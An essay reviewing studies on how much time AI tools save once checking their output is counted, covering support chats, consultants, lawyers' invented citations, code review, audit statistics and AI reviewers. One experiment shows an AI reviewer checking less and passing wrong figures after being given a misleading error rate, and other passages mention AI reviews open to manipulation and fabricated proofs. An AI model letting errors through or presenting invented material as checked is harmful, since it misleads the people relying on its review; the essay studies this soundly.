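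METR looked at eight pieces of work one employee had finished and found that between three and four would not have happened without AI. Those pieces made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. If they were worth nothing, the employee's measured saving would fall by nearly half. They are surely worth something, so the true saving lies between the reduced figure and the measured one. Savings on AI-assisted tasks also shrink when averaged over a whole day. A researcher who gets four times as much done in four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, gets 2.5 times as much done that day.

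Substitution probably affects checking too, although METR did not test this. A mistake in an optional dashboard usually does little harm, so its maker can reasonably check it less. The employee with the largest saving also ran more than two agents at a time on average. Running agents in parallel removes most of the waiting, but someone still has to look at what each one produces.

### Customer support

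The largest gains for beginners come from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 human support agents as their company introduced an assistant that used a GPT-3-generation model to suggest replies during online chats. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), the agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, compared with an earlier estimate of 14%. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Lijo adds that the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly.

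These figures already include the time agents spend checking during the chat, since they have to read a suggestion before sending it. Reading it takes seconds, and if the answer is wrong, the customer will often say so in the next message. A skilled agent still has to read the suggestion but may have had a better reply in mind. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar problem in a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where the best performers worked faster with AI help but their customers were less satisfied and contacted the company again more often.

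In those studies a person sent every message. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which an AI agent talked to customers itself while a worker watched. It covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The trial ran in August 2024, so the agent is older than the paper. The agent handled only standard questions, which made up about 6% of chats. Workers could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring program called them in if it detected trouble.

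Chats became 3.2% shorter overall. Those about standard questions became 16.8% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. To see how the time was spent, Wang and colleagues matched each of the 11,069 chats that the AI agent had started to a similar chat that a person had handled alone.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Chat length | Rating | Customers who came back within a week |
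|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program called in the worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program called in the worker because the customer was annoyed | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

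Workers took over nearly two-thirds of the chats, and each kind of takeover made the chat longer than if a person had handled it from the start. All of the time saved came from chats that the program handled alone. When the program called a worker in to calm an annoyed customer, the worker also made less effort, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think that by then the workers saw little chance of saving the conversation. Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier, which may be why those chats went better, but they may also have chosen easier cases.

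Chat length does not measure a worker's time, because workers handled about three chats at once. The results therefore leave out the minutes workers spent watching chats they never took over. They do include the agent's effect on the other 94% of chats, which got more of the workers' attention, became 1.8% shorter and earned slightly higher ratings.

### Consultants and a task the model handled badly

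The clearest evidence on errors comes from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of ordinary tasks, consultants using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. The experimenters also prepared a task that looked similar but that they knew GPT-4 handled badly. It had a right answer, so they could count mistakes.

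On that task, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 alone took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Those who also had a short introduction to writing prompts took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The introduction made people faster but less accurate, perhaps because it gave them more confidence in the tool.

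The break-even error cost, which is the minutes saved divided by the extra errors, puts a price on this trade. For the consultants who had the introduction, Lijo calculates

(37.7 − 26.2) ÷ (0.845 − 0.600) = 11.5 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

and for the other group 6.8 ÷ 0.139 ≈ 49 minutes. GPT-4 saved time on this task only if someone could find and correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Doing the task again by hand takes about 38. So if a colleague noticed every wrong answer at once, the consultants would come out slightly ahead. If it took ten minutes to notice, or if the client had already acted on the advice, they would lose.

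The published figures don't separate checking time from working time, so it is uncertain how much of this is due to too little checking. But both parts of the experiment used the same tool and similar people, so the different results must come mostly from the tasks. The consultants apparently could not tell from the draft that GPT-4 had made a mistake.

### Stronger models, similar finished work

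Better models should make fewer mistakes like these. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tests how much a better model improves the finished work. In the experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, which took about 26 minutes on average. Some had no AI, and the others each had one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if the grade was five or more.

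On average, AI raised grades from 3.3 to 3.9 and increased base earnings per minute by 81%, mainly because people finished sooner. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

Quality followed a different pattern. For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the models' unaided answers graded. Their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. People with AI improved the weaker models' drafts, but with the strongest models they handed in work well below what the model could have produced alone.

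Merali concludes that users pull good drafts down towards their own level. If so, checking by someone less able than the tool can make the work worse. This is odd given the pay scheme, because anyone who handed in a grade-six draft unchanged would have doubled their pay with almost no effort. Either the participants couldn't recognise a good draft, or they never saw one because their instructions were poorer than those Merali used for the models alone. The experiment doesn't show which. It also used short tasks and a plain chat window. For tasks that needed several steps in other software, the gain in earnings from AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

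Participants took less time, but the quality of their work stayed about the same. This resembles the prediction of Lijo's checking model, in which a better tool saves time but leaves no fewer errors in the finished work. The result doesn't test the model, because nobody measured how long participants spent checking.

### Which kinds of task gain

The largest gains mostly came in trials where workers could quickly see whether the output was right. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers had to write a small web server as fast as possible, and could run automatic tests to see whether it worked. Those with Copilot took 56% less time. The table compares this trial with others, mostly using figures that Lijo collected. The last column is a rough description, not something the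 trials measured.

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI | What shows whether the output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small web server | 56% less | Slightly more finished it, possibly by chance | Automatic tests |
| Support chats, less skilled agents | 30% more issues per hour | Better | The customer's next message |
| Short professional writing | 40% less | Grades 18% higher | Reading it |
| Consulting tasks that suit GPT-4 | 25% less | Better | Reading it |
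| Consulting task that GPT-4 handles badly | 18% to 30% less | 14 to 25 points more wrong answers | Doing the analysis again |
| Physicians' decisions on cases | About two minutes more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher | The physician's own judgement |
| Developers' own large projects, early 2025 | 19% more | No clear change | Reading every line, testing, a colleague's review |

The harm done by errors varies in a similar way. A faulty change to a program that thousands of people use can do a great deal of harm, while a clumsy sentence in a practice letter does almost none. The developers in METR's trial checked closely for that reason, and they got no faster.

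Differences in tasks and tools could also explain part of the pattern. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* attributes the contrast between the Copilot and METR results to task complexity. But Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task of the kind large companies do, and those with AI took about 21% less time, though with a wide margin of error. Complexity alone therefore doesn't rule out a gain. METR's returning developers did the same kind of work in both of its trials and seem to have gone from slower with AI to faster with it within a year, so newer models may speed up tasks that earlier ones didn't.

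The gains also depend on the worker, since people who are slow at a task have more time to save. This fits the large gains for novices in customer support. In an online experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults in late 2025, Cruces and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business problem. Participants who relied heavily on the AI did well on the task even if they put in little effort. When they later had to explain the problem without AI, only those who had also worked hard on it did much better. People who submit AI answers without understanding them are badly placed to notice errors.

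Skill at checking may matter more than general ability. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly gave some people an AI model to help them teach themselves a technical subject. The gains varied widely. People's skill at questioning the model, filtering its answers and verifying them predicted who would benefit, but their grades and prior knowledge did not.

In most of these experiments, errors have little consequence because there is no client and nobody acts on the answer. Under the checking model, participants should therefore check less than they would at work. If they do, the experiments overstate both the time that AI saves and the errors that get through. An experimenter could test this by raising the penalty for mistakes or by telling participants how often the tool errs, but none of these trials did either. The trials also end when the worker hands in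 the result, so the measured time excludes any time the recipient spends dealing with remaining errors.

Nearly all of the trials also tested tools that people used one question or one suggestion at a time. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found no earlier productivity study that separated work with agents from work with chat assistants. METR's follow-up shows that trials of agents are becoming harder to run, because developers who rely on agents refuse to work without them. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone is assigned the same task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of them would decline to take part.

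## Who does the checking, and what does it cost them?

A trial measures time only until the worker hands in the result, so it misses any checking that other people do afterwards. Suppose the analyst from the earlier example sends the unread brief to three colleagues. The analyst has saved eighty minutes, but if each colleague spends forty minutes checking the brief, they lose 120 minutes in total. Together, the four people have spent forty minutes more than if the analyst had written the brief by hand.

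There is less evidence on the cost of checking than on the savings from AI. Researchers have counted code reviews, comments and false citations, but a count doesn't show how long the work took. Most figures in hours are people's estimates of their own time.

### Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox

Law is a hard case for AI because lawyers answer personally for what they tell a court. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that once lawyers have done the checking their duties require, AI will often be worth very little to them. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes the definition behind this claim, which amounts to

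net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

The efficiency gain is the time, salaries and other resources the firm saves. The verification cost is the cost of checking the output by hand for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, gives two reasons why lawyers must check everything. An AI model learns patterns in text and has no built-in connection to the facts, and its users can't see how it reached an answer. Checking matters more when the output is more important. The paradox, Yuvaraj argues, is that any gain in efficiency increases the need to verify correspondingly, which cancels most of the gain. In a later article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

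The definition is almost the same as Frey's "verification tax", but the paradox adds a claim that doesn't follow from the definition. In Lijo's checking model, a mistake that wastes a hundred hours instead of ten justifies about 11.5 more minutes of checking, however much time the tool saved. Those extra minutes could cancel the time saved on a short letter but not on a day of research. For the paradox to hold generally, checking would have to take about as long as the work the tool replaces.

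In legal research, checking could take up most of the time an AI tool saves. In Above the Law, the lawyer Stephen Embry imagines a tool that replaces ten hours of research and produces 25 citations. Somebody has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point. Embry guesses that this could take eight hours or more, which is at least nineteen minutes per case. At five minutes per case, it would take about two hours, and the tool would save nearly eight. Embry's figures are hypothetical, and the time saved depends on how much of each case the lawyer has to read. A lawyer who plans to rely on a case in court should read it anyway.

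*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw in November 2025, makes a similar point. Lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so a fair comparison should count checking time both with and without AI. The article argues that even a draft of 60% quality saves time, because editing is faster than writing from a blank page. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no new data or timed studies, relies on old tests of AI tools, and spends one paragraph of 28 pages on lawyers who never go to court, though the article contains no timings either.

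One reader replied in the comments that invented cases take longer to check than real ones. A lawyer can find a real case quickly, but may search for a long time before concluding that a case does not exist. The reader added that lawyers also have to look for whatever the tool left out.

The cost of checking depends on the task. Writing in Law Journal Newsletters, Leigh Vickery of the legal-services firm Level Legal accepts the paradox but distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which are cheap to check, from core legal work, which is expensive. Read this way, the paradox applies mainly to litigation and formal advice, and AI could still save a firm a good deal of time on everything else.

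### Why lawyers cannot skip the check

In the checking model, a worker should stop checking once the tool's error rate falls below a threshold. Professional rules only partly allow this. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the American Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 that how much they should check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool.

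New York's courts adopted a stricter model rule in 2026, which individual judges can choose to apply. It requires anyone who files a document written with AI to review it carefully and independently make sure it contains no invented cases. Signing the document certifies that they have done this. A lawyer under this rule has to check even if the tool almost never makes a mistake.

Williams, who works for the New York court system, points out that under the rules lawyers should know how often their tools fail, but nobody has collected the evidence. Existing tests measure how often particular tools err at one point in time, but not how serious the errors are or how often a reviewer would catch them. In one test, commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. That test is already out of date, as the critic in Slaw complains, and Williams found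 no maintained benchmark to replace it.

Williams also separates errors in a document, such as a false quotation, from omissions, such as a missing precedent. A lawyer can check a quotation against the source, but the document gives no sign of a missing case. The only sure way to find one is to redo the research. The checking time V in the ceiling formula then equals the time by hand, H, and the tool saves no time. But lawyers who work by hand also miss cases, so a client might reasonably accept a less complete check.

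The share of false citations has not fallen steadily as models have improved. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that ChatGPT had used as its free default, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best 2024 version of GPT-4o, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference didn't match, so these rates exclude real cases that failed to support the argument.

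Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to verify. If every brief had twenty citations, each equally likely to be false, about 22% of briefs would contain at least one invented case at GPT-4o's best rate, and about 74% would at GPT-5.1's rate. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5.1, and this experiment can't show how often current ones invent cases.

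### False citations in court

The Sullivan & Cromwell filing that Frey cites shows how checking can fall to other people. The firm filed the motion, in the case of Prince Global Holdings, on 9 April 2026. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn and attributed some of its errors to AI "hallucinations", meaning misquotations and invented citations or sources. The letter also said that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had pointed out the errors.

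Sullivan & Cromwell already required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, in which they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". According to the letter, the lawyers on this motion did not follow the policy. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, citing the *New York Times*, reports around three dozen errors in total. Some were clerical mistakes that the firm did not attribute to AI, and its usual citation review missed both these and the invented cases.

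The opposing lawyers had to find the errors, Sullivan & Cromwell had to reread everything it had filed in the case, and the court had a corrected motion to read. The letter includes an apology for the burden but no estimate of the hours involved. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in another New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations. The sum may cover more than the time they spent checking.

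Opponents may not always recover their costs. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court refused to make a lawyer pay the other side for fabricated citations, because the other side had not alerted the court to them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) concludes that lawyers may now have to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. If so, every filing needs a second full check, even those without errors.

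Recorded cases of invented material in court have multiplied quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges worldwide had written an estimated 712 decisions about such material, about 90% of them in 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by autumn 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. These counts cover only errors that somebody caught, and they include filings by people without a lawyer.

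The rise in false citations doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless. The use of AI has grown quickly too, so the number would have risen even if everyone had checked as carefully as before. Williams cites a study in which detection software flagged AI-written text in about 1% of a sample of federal civil complaints from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026.

### Code review

Software has better records of who does the checking. In open-source projects, a proposed change is called a pull request, and an experienced member, called a maintainer, reviews it. GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, publicly records each step. METR's trial timed developers mainly while they wrote and tested their own code, so we can learn little from its results about how much time their reviewers spent.

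*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) covers projects owned by Microsoft between 2020 and 2022. The first version of GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages. The researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others, before and after the release.

Contributors who had been least active before the launch gained most, making 43.5% more code changes and 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter made 19% fewer code changes of their own and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, although the evidence for the increase in reviewing is weak. Pull requests needed about 2.4% more reworking before maintainers accepted them.

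Extra reviewing probably can't explain the whole fall in the experts' own output. If they had split their time evenly between reviewing and coding, 6.5% more reviewing would have cut their coding by 6.5%, not 19%. Each review may have taken longer, which a count of reviews can't show, or they may have had other reasons to write less. The researchers also couldn't see who was using Copilot, and the tool was far weaker than today's.

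Maintainers can also use AI to review. In February 2025, GitHub introduced an AI reviewer that comments on a pull request before a person decides whether to accept it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who didn't. Those with the AI reviewer handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. The table separates requests from human accounts and from bots, which are accounts run by software.

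| Effect of the AI reviewer | Human accounts | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests handled per maintainer | 8% more | 5% more |
| Lines of code added per request | 14% fewer | 4% more |
| Rate of acceptance over time, against requests the AI did not review | 4% higher | 21.5% lower |

Human requests jumped in the first month but later fell below the level of the comparison group, while bot requests kept growing. So the AI reviewer seems to have made each small human change quicker to accept and attracted more work overall. But maintainers chose when to adopt it, and some may have done so because they expected more requests. Most of the bots follow fixed rules, such as updating a component when a new version appears, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of requests. The bot results are therefore weak evidence about code that agents write.

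Maintainers call AI contributions "slop" when they are worthless to the project. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked with this or a similar word. They found 1,786. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed at about that level through July.

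Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any requests labelled as bad, and two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. The true number of bad requests is certainly higher, because many maintainers close them without labelling them. The typical labelled request added 33 lines and drew one comment, and maintainers usually closed it within three days, so most probably took little time. A few projects have changed how they work as a result. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after poor AI-written reports took up too much of its maintainers' time.

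*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Of these, 60.7% considered low-effort AI contributions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% a major one, though these are opinions about the burden, not measurements of it. Respondents were willing to review AI-written code if the contributor explained its purpose, kept the change small, tested it and would maintain it later. A contributor who skips those steps saves time but leaves the work to the reviewer. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

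DORA, a research programme at Google, studies AI's effect on whole teams through an annual survey. In 2024, AI use was associated with slower software delivery. In 2025, according to TechTarget (2025), it no longer was, but it was still associated with less stable software, meaning more releases that fail or need urgent repair. Of the nearly 5,000 people surveyed, 90% used AI, more than 80% said it had raised their productivity and 59% said it had improved their code. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, but Google sells AI coding tools and so has little reason to exaggerate that result. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, conclude that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses, so well-run organisations gain and badly run ones get worse.

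### Hypotheses and papers in science

Scientists check ideas by testing them, which often takes a laboratory, materials and months of work. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking hold back the rest.

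The answers are self-reports, and two of the three sponsors belong to a company that sells AI. A longer backlog isn't necessarily a loss. A scientist with thirty ideas and time to test ten can pick the best ten, which is better than having only ten ideas if picking them doesn't take too long. The quarter of respondents whose backlog shrank may have used AI to speed up testing.

Papers need checking too, and some of the figures on this are counts. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before formal review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", which volunteer moderators have to sort from the rest.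 Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education (November 2026). A per-person limit doesn't stop the total from rising if more people submit.

Conferences have similar trouble. Xu, Medappa and Tunc report that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 submissions, and that an AI system produced reviews of them within a day. The organisers would have needed an enormous number of volunteers to write as many by hand, though how far AI reviews can replace human ones is a separate question. Scientific publishing was already growing before AI, so these totals don't show how much of the growth comes from it.

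### Work passed between colleagues

Offices keep no public record of who corrected whose work, so the evidence comes from surveys. The best-known one, reported in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, September 2025), introduced the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and a Stanford University laboratory surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with.

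The researchers used those answers and the respondents' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month for each affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. The estimate depends on people remembering how long an annoying task took and on their guess that AI had produced the work. The researchers also didn't compare it with the time people spent correcting poor work that colleagues had done without AI, some of which AI may have replaced.

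In the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the average user of generative AI saves a little over two hours a week. If that figure and the estimate above are both right, dealing with one bad document takes its recipient about as much time as AI saves an average user in a week. The sender may have saved only a few minutes by not checking the document, so skipping the check could easily take more time overall than it saves.

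## Can checking be made cheap?

There is a good case that the burden of checking AI output is temporary. In the ceiling formula, H ÷ (P + L + V), the checking time V is long when drafts often contain errors, when the errors are hard to see, or when only a skilled person can look for them. All of these conditions can change. The success rate of OpenAI's models on GDPval more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. One AI model can now review another's draft for a few cents. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that would have taken expert referees months. If other work goes the same way, people may one day check AI drafts about as rarely as they check a calculator's arithmetic.

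### Fewer errors

Under the optimal-checking model, a firm can stop checking only once it knows that its tool rarely errs. Suppose the firm can accept an error in one draft in a hundred. It audits 100 drafts thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would still be 0.99^100, or 37%, so the result proves little. The chance falls below 5% only after 299 clean drafts. In general, to be 95% confident,

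clean drafts needed ≈ 3 ÷ tolerable error rate

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because 5% is one in twenty. A firm that can tolerate errors in 5% of drafts needs about 60 clean audits, and one that can tolerate errors in only 0.1% needs about 3,000.

Even a good tool may fail this test. At the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, the firm needs 352 clean drafts in a row. A tool that errs in 0.5% of drafts is good enough to use unchecked at that threshold, but has only a 17% chance of passing. A tool that errs in 0.1% of drafts has a 70% chance. If the auditors find one error, the firm can continue the test, but it then needs about 560 drafts in total with no second error.

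The audits also take time. In the same example, a check that finds 95% of errors takes about 15 minutes, so 352 checks take 88 hours. A company that produces thousands of similar briefs a year would soon recover those hours, but a firm that produces fifty would need seven years to finish the audit. The result holds only for one kind of task and, strictly, for one version of the model. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 between April and September 2026, and a firm that switched would have had to restart the audit or assume that the new model was no worse.

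Still, the rule can justify less checking. In one experiment, Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, write 140 short briefs. Each gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from their quarterly filings, and none contained an error. By the formula, the error rate is probably below 2.1%. Lijo had assumed that a full check takes 27 minutes and that an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. About 67 clean drafts would therefore have been enough to justify stopping the full checks. The 140 drafts covered only 20 sets of filings, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than 140 independent audits.

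These briefs are easy to audit because each figure either matches the filing or doesn't. A firm can't count clean drafts as reliably when its auditors disagree about whether the work is right, as they might over a legal argument.

### Sources, confidence scores and tests

A tool can also make checking quicker by giving its sources and marking the answers most likely to be wrong. Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much checking this saves on document work in regulated finance. It tested four AI models on six kinds of task, such as pulling details out of a fund's terms, screening names against a list, and working out whether a closing balance agrees with the transactions. Each model did every kind of task in three set-ups, with three runs of each case.

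Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed a demonstration standard, which required getting everything right in one run on one case. Ahuja thinks this is roughly what managers see when they approve a pilot project. Only 32 met a production standard, which required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and runs, the same answer whenever the input was the same, cited passages that appear in the source, and higher stated confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. Of the 25 combinations that passed only the demonstration, 22 weren't accurate enough. The other three were accurate but gave different answers on different runs.

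Ahuja then calculated how much output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items. The reviewer starts with the answers that have the lowest stated confidence and stops at a cutoff. Ahuja set the cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, because a firm would also have to set its cutoff before seeing new work.

| Set-up | Output a person must review | Combinations within the 1% limit | Accuracy before review | Average running time |
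|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 100% | 20 of 20 | 96.2% | 9.7 seconds |
| With sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 seconds |
| With sources, confidence and a self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 seconds |

Without confidence scores, a reviewer has no reason to skip any answers. Asking the model for sources and confidence scores halved the review and added about two seconds, but in three of 20 cases more than 1% of items were still wrong after review. In the third set-up, the model also reread its answers against the source. This cut review a little further but took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up, and errors exceeded the 1% limit in four cases. In hindsight, a reviewer would have had to check about 47% of that set-up's output to stay within the limit, so checking only 44% was probably too little in some cases.

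The saving depends on a weak signal. The second set-up averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Ahuja's own production standard is 0.70. The 1% limit also applies to items, not documents. If each document has twelve items and errors fall at random, a 1% error rate would still leave errors in about 11% of documents.

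Ahuja did not time any reviewers, so 49% is a share of the output, not of reviewing time. The least confident answers may take the longest to check, though a cited passage should speed up each check. The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error in the items they check. Most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones, and Ahuja says the comparison between set-ups is too small to be definitive.

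The materials used for checking can also contain errors. One of Ahuja's answer keys put a client in the wrong regulatory category, so the scoring marked two models' correct answers wrong and a third model's mistake right. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja noticed the problem only because one result looked implausible.

Automatic tests, which made the Copilot trial's web server quick to check, have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of programming tasks that OpenAI cleaned up in 2024, and tests decide whether an AI model's solution counts as correct. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the company still found flawed tests and that material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training. If a benchmark's tests can still be faulty after a clean-up, a company can't assume that its everyday tests are sound.

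### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could spare people much of the remaining checking. Lijo tested one on the same kind of brief by planting a wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a number from the wrong period or another company. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model than the one that wrote the drafts, reviewed them. It could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours.

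In the main comparison, 30% of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it let none of them through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and let 22.5% of the briefs go out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, for each brief this saved about 21 minutes of checking but caused 135 minutes of later work.

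This is over-trust, and it came entirely from the reviewer checking less. The reviewer corrected the brief in all 20 reviews in which it opened a line that exposed the wrong figure. A warning hardly helped. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. Lijo cites a study of AI code reviewers in which deleting misleading information worked but warning the reviewers about it did not.

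The result is more encouraging than it looks. The reviewer skipped lookups because its instructions priced them like a person's time, but at list prices the more than 540 sessions in the experiment would have cost $9.27, or under two cents each. With all nine lookups, the reviewer caught every planted error. A firm could require all nine, at a trivial cost compared with a ten-hour mistake. But a list of nine lookups was enough only because Lijo knew in advance where an error could be. No such list exists for a research memo that might have left out an important case.

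A reviewer is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu also have doubts about AI checkers.

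Lijo's experiment can't show how large the overlap is, because Lijo planted the errors instead of using ones the writing model had made. Ahuja's self-check tests this more directly, since the same model wrote and reread the answers. Average accuracy was 94.8% both with and without the self-check.

AI review may work better when the reviewing model comes from another company. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on a problem in economic theory while OpenAI's Codex tried to refute its results. The pair caught three of its own false claims, and Koren believes a single model would have missed at least one of them. This is only one example, and Koren also sorted the objections by hand and ran numerical checks.

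Koren also cites less encouraging tests. In one, AI judges sometimes gave almost full marks to false derivations. In another, the strongest model wrote "proofs" of false theorems about 29% of the time. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed the use of AI throughout scientific work in *AI for Auto-Research* and concluded that models produce plausible results faster than they can verify them. They also found that AI-written reviews of papers can be coherent but lenient, and open to manipulation. None of these sources measures how often a writer and a reviewer miss the same error, which a firm would need to know to judge how much a second model would help.

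### Formal proof

A checker that contains no language model can't share a language model's blind spots. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians skip steps that their readers can fill in, but a Lean proof has to include them all.

In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof much as other languages check that a program doesn't put text where a number belongs. A person or an AI model can find the proof by any method. Lean expands it into full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier results by fixed rules of logic, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Those results ultimately rest on axioms, which are assumed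 without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three of them.

The author's error rate therefore hardly matters. A model could write a thousand wrong proofs for every right one, and the kernel would reject the wrong ones using only some computer time, without anyone having to read them.

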